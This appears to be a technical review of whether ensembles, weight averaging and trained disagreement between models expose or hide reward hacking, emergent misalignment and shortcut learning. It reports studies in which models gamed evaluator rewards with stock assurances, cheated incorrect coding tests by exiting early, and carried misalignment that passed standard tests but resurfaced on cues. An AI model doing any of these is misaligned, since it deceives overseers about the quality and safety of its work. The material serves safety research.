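Uncertainty-weighted scoring relies on disagreement to expose bad answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what disagreement can detect. In the simplest version of their model, judge j gives an answer the score

q + c + uⱼ

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error common to all judges, and uⱼ is an error specific to that judge, independent of the others. For J judges:

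variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected variance among the judges' scores = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The common error c appears in the first formula but not in the second, so the disagreement among the judges is the same however large c is. Detecting c requires information from outside the ensemble, because a bad answer that every judge overrates by 2 gets the same scores as a better answer that every judge rates correctly.

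Correlated errors also make an ensemble less effective than its size suggests. If the average correlation between two reward models' errors is ρ, J reward models reduce variance as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab found that panels of four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of reward models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

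They also bounded how much best-of-n can exploit the remaining error. If the average error on a given prompt has variance v, and errors have no unusually heavy tails, the selected answer is overrated by at most √(2v · ln n) on average, apart from any offset shared by all answers. Squaring the number of candidates, for example from 16 to 256, raises this limit by a factor of 1.4.

Ensembling five judges gave modest results on school mathematics problems. A very small language model wrote up to 32 solutions for each of 120 test problems, and each method picked one. With all five judges and 32 solutions, the plain mean of the judges' scores picked a correct solution for 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge and 36.7% for a perfect judge. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores both reached 10.8%, too close to the mean to count as an improvement. Ensembling made the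 selected solutions considerably less overrated, but only a few more of them were correct. The small model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

The error that all ensemble members share is also hard to measure. Researchers often use one stronger judge as a stand-in for true quality, but independent noise in that judge's scores then looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that a second reference can correct for this if the two references' errors are unrelated, for instance when one is an exact answer checker and the other is a separate reward model.

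### Four different evaluators, one collapse

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), the evaluators came from different developers and had different pretraining data, which should make shared errors less likely. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator, given the solution, assigned to "Yes" in response to "Is the answer correct?".

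When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as when the reward came from the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer many times.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the reward over four evaluators: the model itself and fixed versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model was again producing stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

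Averaging log probabilities is already a fairly cautious way to combine evaluators. If three of them give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average corresponds to a probability of only 0.31, so one very low probability would have removed most of the model's reward. However, one of the four evaluators was the model in training, so the evaluators were not fully independent of the solutions they scored.

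Giving a single evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the training problems worked better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the answers in the evaluator's instructions for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training. When they included them for 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

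## Can averaging hide rare bad generalization?

Bad generalization can be rare across runs or across inputs. A *rare bad run* is one of the few training runs whose seed produces a badly behaved model. A *rare bad input* is one that a model seldom receives and on which many or all runs behave badly. Averaging models often suppresses the effect of a bad run, but it doesn't correct the behavior on a bad input when all runs agree. An average score can hide either problem.

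### One bad run among fifty

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model 50 times, each with a different random seed. On one request, 49 of the runs begin their answer with a harmless token (a word or piece of a word) and one begins with a harmful token. For simplicity, suppose each run gives its first token a probability of 1.

In a majority vote, the harmless token wins by 49 to 1. Even a small vote gives good protection if bad seeds are rare. When one in 50 seeds is bad, a vote among five runs goes wrong only if at least three are bad, which happens about once in 13,000 draws.

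Averaging the probabilities leaves the harmful token with a probability of 1/50, or 2%. *Greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token, then gives the harmless opening, though it could fail if the other 49 runs favoured so many different openings that none got more than 2%. *Sampling* picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so about 2% of answers begin with the harmful token. Over 100 such requests, the chance of at least one harmful opening is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

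Many systems sample at a *temperature* T below 1, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the harmful token's probability falls from 2% to 0.02²/(0.02² + 0.98²), or about 0.04%.

A harmful opening does not always lead to a harmful answer, because the next token also depends on all 50 runs. If the 49 good runs return to a refusal, a second harmful token also has a probability of only 2%. But Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so runs that would never start a harmful answer may still continue one. The share of harmful answers could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

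Sampling from averaged probabilities makes the bad behaviour likely to affect more deployments, but less often in each, without reducing its average rate. A developer who deploys one randomly chosen run has a 2% chance of getting the bad one, which then opens every answer to this request harmfully. If the developer instead deploys an ensemble of 50 runs with new seeds, there is a 64% chance that at least one is bad, but each bad run adds only 2 percentage points to the probability of a harmful opening.

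*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) studies how to combine models when some may be unsafe and nobody knows which. It shows that a single unsafe model can compromise an ordinary average of probabilities. Taking the median probability for each output is more robust, and in the example above it gives the harmful token a probability of zero. The paper's practical method, consensus sampling, either produces an output or abstains, and its risk is comparable to that of the safest models in the group. The method works only if the safe models' outputs overlap. If three safe models always gave three different answers, for example, the median probability of every answer would be zero.

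### The same run in a weight average

A model soup of k runs adds the mean of their updates to the pretrained weights, so a bad run's update is scaled by 1/k. If the model's scores changed linearly with its weights, this would dilute the bad run's effect on the *log-odds* of the harmful token, ln(p/(1 − p)). Diluting log-odds lowers the token's probability much more here than averaging the runs' probabilities does.

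Suppose the good runs give the harmful token a probability of 0.03% (log-odds of −8) and the bad run gives it 98% (log-odds of +4). A soup of k runs, one of them bad, then has log-odds of −8 + 12/k.

| Runs combined, including one bad run | Average of the probabilities | Weight average, assuming linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 12% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.04% |

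To a linear approximation, a soup of 50 runs is almost as safe as a good run. A bad run can still have a noticeable effect if it moved so much further from the pretrained weights than the others that even 1/50 of its update matters. A loss barrier may also separate it from the other runs and make the averaged model perform badly. The developer therefore has to test the averaged model.

Some developers already average the final weights of equivalent runs with different seeds. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a Cohere language model, calls this *seed merging* and describes it as a way to reduce the risk of overfitting and make the model more robust.

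### Averaging keeps what models share

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested what happens to a trait that only one of the averaged models has. They expected averaging to preserve traits the models share and to lose most of the traits they don't.

In their first experiments, they fine-tuned BERT models to classify film reviews as positive or negative and taught each model a different shortcut. They inserted special tokens into part of the training data and labeled those examples by a simple rule, such as which of two tokens came first. Training continued until each model followed its rule on more than 95% of test examples.

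Averaging the weights of six such models almost entirely removed the six shortcuts. Accuracy on the tests for each shortcut fell to around chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews was slightly higher than for the individual models. Averaging just two models also removed both their shortcuts. But when two models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, the average kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and mostly lost the other two.

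A second experiment measured memorized text. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, three times, each time on 3,000 news extracts, 1,000 of which were the same in every run. The memorization score in the table is 1 for the original GPT-2, and lower scores mean more memorization.

| Extracts | A model trained on them | Average of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Used to train only one model | 0.22 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
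| Used to train all three models | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The averaged model had memorized the common extracts almost as thoroughly as the individual models. For the other extracts, averaging moved the score slightly more than halfway back to the original GPT-2's. Averaging almost completely removed the special-token shortcuts but only weakened this memorization, so how much of a bad run remains in a soup depends on the trait as well as on k.

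Zaman and colleagues also averaged two tweet classifiers, one with a gender bias and one with an age bias. The gap in predictions between men and women fell from 0.122 to 0.047, and the gap between age groups fell from 0.185 to 0.063. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Training one model on both datasets left a gender gap of 0.033 and an age gap of 0.099, so averaging was not clearly better for these biases. Averaging was clearly better for the special-token shortcuts, because a single model trained on all the data kept most of them.

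These models had different flaws because they had different training data. Runs that differ only in seed are trained on the same data and can learn the same shortcuts. All 100 BERT runs, for example, learned to rely on matching words. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that averaging removes a flaw only if the models don't share it.

Averaging also removes good traits that few runs have. In a soup of the 48 grammaticality models that Juneja and colleagues trained, the outlier that generalized best would have a weight of about 2%, the same as one bad run in 50. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe successful merging as reinforcing the directions in which the runs' updates agree and suppressing those that conflict. If only a minority of runs learned the intended rule, averaging may suppress that rule too. *Fuse to Forget* focuses its main experiments on traits that either one model or all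 of them had, so it is hard to predict from them how much of the rule would survive if 30% of runs had learned it.

### Inputs on which every run fails

The next table gives the chance of a harmful first token when one, most or all of 50 runs fail on an input. Each run again assigns probability 1 to its answer.

| Runs that choose the harmful token | Majority vote | Averaged probabilities, greedy | Averaged probabilities, sampled | Weight average |
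|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 0% | 0% | 2% | Probably low, needs testing |
| 30 of 50 | 100% | 100% | 60% | Needs testing |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Probably close to 100% |

An input that triggers the same bad behaviour in every run gets through every method, as the exploits shared by all the reward models did. (A weight average could differ if averaging broke the network, but that would probably damage good behaviour too.)

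The runs might also fail on different inputs. Suppose each of 50 runs gives a harmful opening on a different 0.1% of inputs. A vote eliminates all of these failures, but if the system samples from the averaged probabilities, 5% of inputs can produce a harmful opening, each with a probability of 2%. The overall rate is still 5% × 2% = 0.1%, but the failures are harder to reproduce, because a tester who repeats the offending request will usually get a harmless answer.

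Finding a rare input that triggers bad behaviour takes more test inputs, and training more runs does not help. If one input in 10,000 triggers the behaviour in every run, a random test set of 1,000 inputs has less than a 10% chance of containing such an input, whether the developer tests one run or 50. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 inputs. A targeted search may find one sooner, but the developer needs some idea of what to look for.

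### How many runs does it take to see a bad one?

By contrast, a developer needs many runs to find a rare bad one. If a share q of seeds is bad, n independent runs include no bad one with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 2%, ten runs miss the problem with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. The last column of the table gives an upper bound on q when none of the runs is bad, set at the value where that result has a probability of only 5%.

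| Number of runs | Chance of seeing no bad run if 2% of seeds are bad | 95% upper limit on the share of bad seeds after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 78% |
| 5 | 90% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 149 | 4.9% | 2.0% |

If 2% of seeds produce bad runs, a developer needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run, and 299 if 1% do. Few developers can afford to fine-tune a large model that many times.

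Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, used ten seeds per task, citing earlier findings that five to ten are enough to estimate the variance. Ten seeds may be enough to measure ordinary variation between runs, but they will usually miss bad generalization that occurs in only one run in 50.

A mean and a standard deviation can also hide failures that did occur. On one version of RTE, a small entailment dataset, the ten RoBERTa models fine-tuned by Bui and colleagues had a mean accuracy of 72.9% and a standard deviation of 16.7 points (reported as variance, though the paper's formula is for a standard deviation). Six runs with 86% accuracy and four with 53%, close to guessing, would give almost exactly these numbers, yet none of those runs would be near the mean.

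Averaging the scores of several runs can hide a bad run, while combining their outputs in the deployed model can suppress it. Suppose 49 runs give harmful answers to 0.1% of requests and one gives them to 60%. The mean is 1.3%, which is not close to the rate of any run. If the developer deploys a majority vote of all 50, the other runs outvote the bad one. If the developer reports the mean and releases one run chosen at random, there is a 2% chance that users get the bad one. Reporting each run's score, or at least the worst, would reveal the problem.

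Ensembles can mislead testers too if the test settings differ from the deployment settings. In the example with 50 runs, testers using greedy decoding would find no harmful openings, but about 2% of answers would begin harmfully when the deployed system sampled at a temperature of 1.

### Emergent misalignment from seed to seed

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow harmful fine-tuning can cause, may depend heavily on the seed. Five studies from 2026 are relevant to whether averaging would help, but none averaged the weights or outputs of its runs. Direct tests are hard to find, so the implications for averaging below are inferences.

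In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They used two seeds for all but one of the models. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code model's mean rating was, for the five models with a statistically significant gap (marked with an asterisk) on at least one seed.

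| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only two of the 12 models were misaligned on both seeds, and three were misaligned on just one. For those three, the seed may affect how strong the misalignment is more than whether it occurs. All their gaps were positive, and Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance on the first seed (p = 0.051).

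Averaging the two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs would probably give another misaligned model, because both runs are misaligned. For the three inconsistent models, the result would depend on whether most seeds resemble the first or the second, and two seeds are too few to tell. Two clean runs are also too few to show that a model is safe from emergent misalignment, since by the calculation above, up to 78% of seeds could still be bad.

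Stopping training early was a more promising remedy for misalignment that both seeds share. In the seven runs with significant misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. But the safe stopping point varied with the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a stopping point chosen from one run might be too late for the next. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice were misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of the task performance.

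### Is there a better-aligned run to find?

If some runs learned the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, a developer could select them or try to make them the majority. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such runs by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules. Among pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, the largest difference in alignment shrank steadily as they tested the models on more answers, which suggests that much of it was measurement noise. They found no run that was substantially better aligned at an equal or lower training loss.

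If seeds behave like learning-rate schedules, the runs share the misalignment, and averaging them would preserve it. Zhang and colleagues say the runs may all have reached the same local minimum of the loss, or different minima that all produce misalignment. Their search covered only one model and one dataset for this question, and would probably have missed a well-aligned solution that occurs in only 2% of runs.

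Earlier work by Arturi and colleagues also suggests that the runs share the problem. They found that fine-tuning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on different harmful tasks changed the weights within a shared subspace, a limited set of directions. If different seeds do the same, their updates will tend to reinforce one another in a soup. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code in models of that size.

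### How robust is the effect?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) dispute how robust emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

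Runs that differ only in seed train on the same data, so they all have the same difference in answer length. If answer length drives the change in behaviour, averaging over seeds will not remove its effect and may make it look more reliable than it is. The remedy is to change the data, as Rao and colleagues did.

One study tested whether signs in the weights reveal when a model becomes misaligned. An earlier study had reported that the direction of the weight updates turns sharply at that point, but in the new experiments such turns did not consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour. A developer who wants to leave misaligned runs out of a weight average therefore can't rely on this sign and has to test how each run behaves. The new experiments used a single base model, so other models may differ.

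Behavioural tests that produce only one score can also hide differences between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviours they showed.

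If two runs misbehaved in different ways, averaging their weights might weaken both behaviours, as in *Fuse to Forget*. Sampling from their averaged probabilities would instead give a mixture of the two. But Domingues and colleagues used one seed per combination of model and dataset, so their results don't show how much misbehaviour varies between seeds. They also cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some remedies only hid the misalignment. The treated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. If every run reacts to the same rare cue, averaging will not fix the misbehaviour.

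### Counting runs instead of answers

A study can test thousands of answers and still have very little evidence about seeds. Suppose it has R runs and tests m answers from each. The variance of the overall mean score is

(variance between runs)/R + (variance between answers)/(R · m)

For example, suppose the runs' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the answers within a run have a standard deviation of 0.4. With five runs and 100 answers from each, the standard error of the mean is 0.040. Treating the 500 answers as independent ignores the variation between runs and gives 0.018, less than half the correct value. Testing 10,000 answers per run would reduce the standard error only to 0.036, because there are still only five runs.

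In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reanalysed their results with this problem in mind. They had used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on coding problems with incorrect tests. A model could pass these tests by cheating, for instance by ending the program before they ran. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other situations. The researchers hoped to prevent this by first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented such cheating as acceptable.

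The documents made the misalignment worse. The error bars in the main comparison were calculated from test answers pooled across runs, which can understate the variation between runs, so in an appendix Jose and Stastny compared the runs using a single score for each. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual division gives a difference this large. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008, the lowest possible for a comparison of this size.

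The conclusion held under the stricter analysis, so the effect of the documents does not appear to come from one or two unusual seeds. Averaging the four runs would probably not remove the effect, because all four scored higher than every run without the documents. But the analysis provides little evidence about rare seeds. If 2% of seeds gave a much worse model, or a much better one, there would be a 92% chance that four runs included none of them.

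Some runs in the setting without the documents never learned to cheat, and they showed no comparable rise in misalignment. Jose and Stastny plotted them separately from the cheating runs, since a single mean would have described neither group. Because the tests were incorrect, cheating runs passed more of them than honest runs. A greedy soup that selected runs by tests passed would therefore favour the cheating runs and leave out the honest ones.

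## What can disagreement between runs show that their average cannot?

Averaging discards information about where runs differ. Suppose four runs estimate the probability that a photo shows a cow:

| Photo | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal in thick fog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cow standing on sand | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average is the same for both photos, but the separate outputs show that the foggy photo is hard for every run, while runs that follow different rules disagree on the photo with sand. The training data did not determine which of those rules a run would learn, but the correct label for the photo with sand would show which runs to keep.

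### One label that decides between two rules

The example of the cow on sand comes from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022). In its hypothetical training set, all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so a model can label every photo correctly by looking at either the animal or the background. One labelled photo of a cow on sand is enough to show which rule is correct.

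Disagreement between runs helps a developer find such a photo. Suppose 50 of 1,000 unlabelled photos show an animal on the other animal's usual background. If the developer labels ten photos at random, there is only a 40% chance that at least one will show which rule is right. If some runs follow each rule, the developer can find this out by labelling just one photo on which the runs disagree.

Choosing a single run also works when most runs follow the proxy and would win a vote, because a developer with a label that distinguishes the proxy from the intended rule needs only one run that learned the intended rule.

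| Share of runs with the intended rule | Vote of five follows it | At least one of five has it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | under 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.94 | over 0.99 |

Real models follow rules less strictly, so one label may mislead. Lee and colleagues prove that, to pick the best of N candidates with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to label

m = 2 · ln(2N/δ)/Δ²

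randomly chosen new inputs, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best candidate and the runner-up. For two candidates, a gap of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, m is about 35. With 20 candidates it rises only to about 54, but with two candidates and a gap of 0.1 it is almost 880. Labelling the inputs with the most disagreement usually takes far fewer.

The 100 BERT runs, which used ordinary seeds, suggest that choosing between runs can help where they disagree but can't fix errors that nearly all of them share. On HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, the best and worst runs disagree 66% of the time, so a few labels would identify the better one. But even the best run did little better than guessing on the misleading pairs as a whole, and choosing can't improve on the best run. On passive sentences, where the runs averaged 1% accuracy, five random runs would disagree on at most about 5% of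 pairs and agree on the wrong answer for nearly all the rest.

### DivDis: diversify, then choose

If every seed leads to the same proxy, a developer can train models to disagree. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads. All the heads learn from the labelled training data, and an extra term pushes their predictions apart on unlabelled new inputs. The loss has three parts, each summed over the heads or pairs of heads:

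loss = training loss + λ₁ · mutual information + λ₂ · KL(head's label shares, expected label shares)

*Mutual information* measures how much one head's predictions reveal about another's. It is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. If two heads always gave opposite answers, each head's predictions would completely reveal the other's, and mutual information would be as high as if they always agreed. DivDis therefore penalizes a head that reverses another head's rule. The last term keeps a head from giving all the new inputs the same label.

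After training, the developer labels the inputs on which the heads differ most (usually 16 in these experiments) and keeps the head that gets the most right. Sometimes no new labels are necessary, because a heat map of the image regions each head relies on may show the developer which head uses the background.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training image but not in every unlabelled image. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8% worst-group accuracy. Using labels to choose the better of two ordinary models gave 36.0%, because both had learned to rely on the background. DivDis reached 82.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from training the heads to differ, and the labels helped only once there was a good head to choose.

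On one of four tasks with celebrity photos, where the label was wavy hair and the shortcut was high cheekbones, DivDis had a lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training (67.1% compared with 71.9%). DivDis also brought a smaller improvement when the shortcut occurred naturally. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the drain that doctors insert to treat them, and a classifier can learn to look for the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a diseased case above a healthy one) from 0.717 to 0.737.

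### D-BAT: one model after another

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains a first model normally, then trains a separate second model to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. For two labels, the second model minimizes

training loss + α · average of −ln[p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0)]

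where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the label in brackets. If the first model gives label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second does the same and 0.20 when the second gives it 0.1.

The unlabelled inputs must separate features that always occur together in training. They don't have to come from the test distribution, but the choice of inputs matters. The table covers three tasks in which a simple shortcut predicts every training label. It compares the accuracy of a single ordinary model with that of the better of two D-BAT models on test images where the shortcut does not predict the label.

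| Intended feature and shortcut | Ordinary model | D-BAT, unlabelled test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit's shape, colour | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Clothing, digit beside it | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicle, digit beside it | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The 90.1% is for an easier version with five digits, on which the ordinary model scored 27.1%. Pagliardini and colleagues left ordinary ensembles out of this comparison because they expected every member to learn the shortcut, as happened in Lin and colleagues' experiment with a single colour.

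They did compare two-model ensembles on more natural data. On Camelyon, the tumour dataset, an ordinary ensemble scored 80.9% at a new hospital and a D-BAT ensemble 91.9%. The better D-BAT model alone scored 93.1%, so averaging it with its partner lowered the score by about a point. On Waterbirds, the better model also beat the D-BAT ensemble, 88.7% to 87.5%. On a third dataset, of household objects, the average did better than either model alone.

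D-BAT can also fail by creating a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can learn to recognize them and reverse its answers on them, without learning any new feature of the objects.

### Getting the coin or going right

*Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept that a system learned in training to situations where its possible meanings no longer coincide. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied it to goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When the coin is elsewhere, an ordinary agent tends to run past it.

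ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, works in four steps:

1. The agent learns in the original levels, where it receives rewards.
2. It explores 50 new levels with the coin elsewhere and saves images, without receiving any reward.
3. ACE uses these images to produce two candidate reward functions, which in this experiment corresponded to getting the coin and going right.
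4. A person sees one typical image for each candidate and picks the right one, and the agent then trains on that candidate in the new levels.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried an agent that maximized the average of the two candidates, without a human choosing between them. They tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
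| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Average of the two candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Candidate reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

Having a human choose once between two images did six points better than averaging. Averaging still did fairly well, probably because an agent can often fetch the coin and then go right. It would be less useful if pursuing one goal ruled out the other.

This is the most direct test of the approach on goal misgeneralization, but the developer was testing its own product in a single game. The test did not include an ordinary ensemble of reward functions, and the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

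### How much disagreement to demand

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of ACE for classifiers that addresses a problem with DivDis and D-BAT, which can push models to disagree too much. If the background is misleading in 10% of new photos, the animal rule and the background rule disagree on only that 10%. DivDis pushes its heads to be independent, and if cows and camels are equally common, two independent heads disagree on 50% of the photos, including many where both rules give the same answer. D-BAT pushes for disagreement on every new photo.

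ACE requires only a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the share of new inputs on which the candidate rules differ. With 100 unlabelled photos and a bound of 10%, it selects the five photos on which the first head most favours "cow" and the second "camel", and the five on which the reverse is most true. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those ten photos but not on the other 90. It repeats the selection as the heads change.

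Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets with shortcuts that always worked in training, using three seeds for each setting. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat both at a mix rate of 0.1, and ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat them at mix rates of 0.5 and above. But the higher bound worked poorly when the true mix rate was below it, so a developer still needs a reasonable estimate of the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues propose ways to get one from held-out data without labels for the new inputs.

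### Rules that differ and are all wrong

Disagreement alone doesn't lead to the intended rule. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that a large set of rules can fit the training data and differ widely on new inputs while none of them does better than guessing. For example, if the correct labels for two new inputs are 1 and 1, three rules could answer (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). No two of these rules agree on more than half the inputs, and none is right on more than half.

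In practice, DivDis and D-BAT find useful rules because networks learn some features more easily than others, and the intended feature is often one of the easier ones. The choice of network and pretraining therefore matters. In Benoit and colleagues' tests on two standard image datasets, using the second-best model instead of the best reduced accuracy by up to 20 points, and the best model differed between the datasets. Using unlabelled data with an unsuitable mix rate reduced accuracy by up to 30 points.

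Adding candidates did not make up for a poor choice of pretrained model. With one pretrained model, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% on Waterbirds-CC with two heads and 48.4% with five. Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would always pick the best candidate, so these failures come from the search for rules, not from the final choice among candidates.

### Asking a person

After deployment, an ensemble can also withhold its answer or refer the case to a person when its members disagree. The developer then doesn't have to decide in advance which member is right, but someone has to decide the referred cases.

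If a system referred an ordinary MNLI pair to a person whenever any of the 100 BERT runs disagreed with the others, it would refer at least 28% of the pairs. Its error rate on the rest would be at most 7.5%, compared with about 16% for a single run on all pairs. All 100 runs are wrong on about a third of the pairs that a typical run gets wrong. Disagreement would miss most of these shared errors, though it may reveal a few where the runs chose different wrong labels.

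Referring disagreements for checking is worthwhile only if enough of the referred answers would have been wrong. If a check costs $1 and an uncorrected mistake costs $20, more than 5% of them must be wrong. A system could refer fewer cases by requiring at least a fifth of the runs to dissent, but it would then ignore a lone dissenting run even if that run had learned the intended rule.

Training models to disagree can make these warnings more informative. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models to recognize five kinds of object, then showed them pictures from an unrelated dataset. Ordinary ensembles were often over 90% confident in their answers, while ensembles trained to disagree, using a method called D-BAT, mostly stayed below 70%. On familiar pictures, the ordinary ensembles were 92% accurate and the D-BAT ensembles were 91.2% accurate.

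### Tests on language models

Early results on text were encouraging. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of MNLI in which words such as "never" and "nobody" predict contradiction perfectly during training. Worst-group accuracy was 22.8% with ordinary training, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and 71.5% with DivDis. Daniels and colleagues report competitive results with ACE on a benchmark in which a language model has to detect tampered measurements, even though ACE did not use the untrusted measurements that other methods rely on.

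Later work suggests that the methods may not transfer easily to language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training methods that beat ordinary ensembles on images but did not appear to help language models. Training for disagreement only on difficult examples produced either the same solutions as ordinary ensembles or new shortcuts. Ordinary ensembles of small language models did outperform larger single models on unfamiliar text. Another obstacle is finding suitable unlabelled data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) tries to avoid this problem by training image classifiers to disagree without a separate set of unfamiliar inputs.

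Disagreement has also been a poor guide to which comparisons people should label. Afrin and Shihab recount that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that selecting comparisons with an ensemble of language reward models worked no better than selecting them at random. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. This may be partly because the members don't disagree when they all make the same error.

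A language model's answers can agree with one another even when the instructions are ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on tasks whose descriptions left out necessary details. On average, the programs varied 2.79 times as much as those written from the original descriptions. Yet on one benchmark, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically for 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark version. A system that asked for clarification only when its attempts disagreed would have asked nothing on at least half of those tasks. These were repeated samples from one model, however, and separate fine-tuning runs might differ more.
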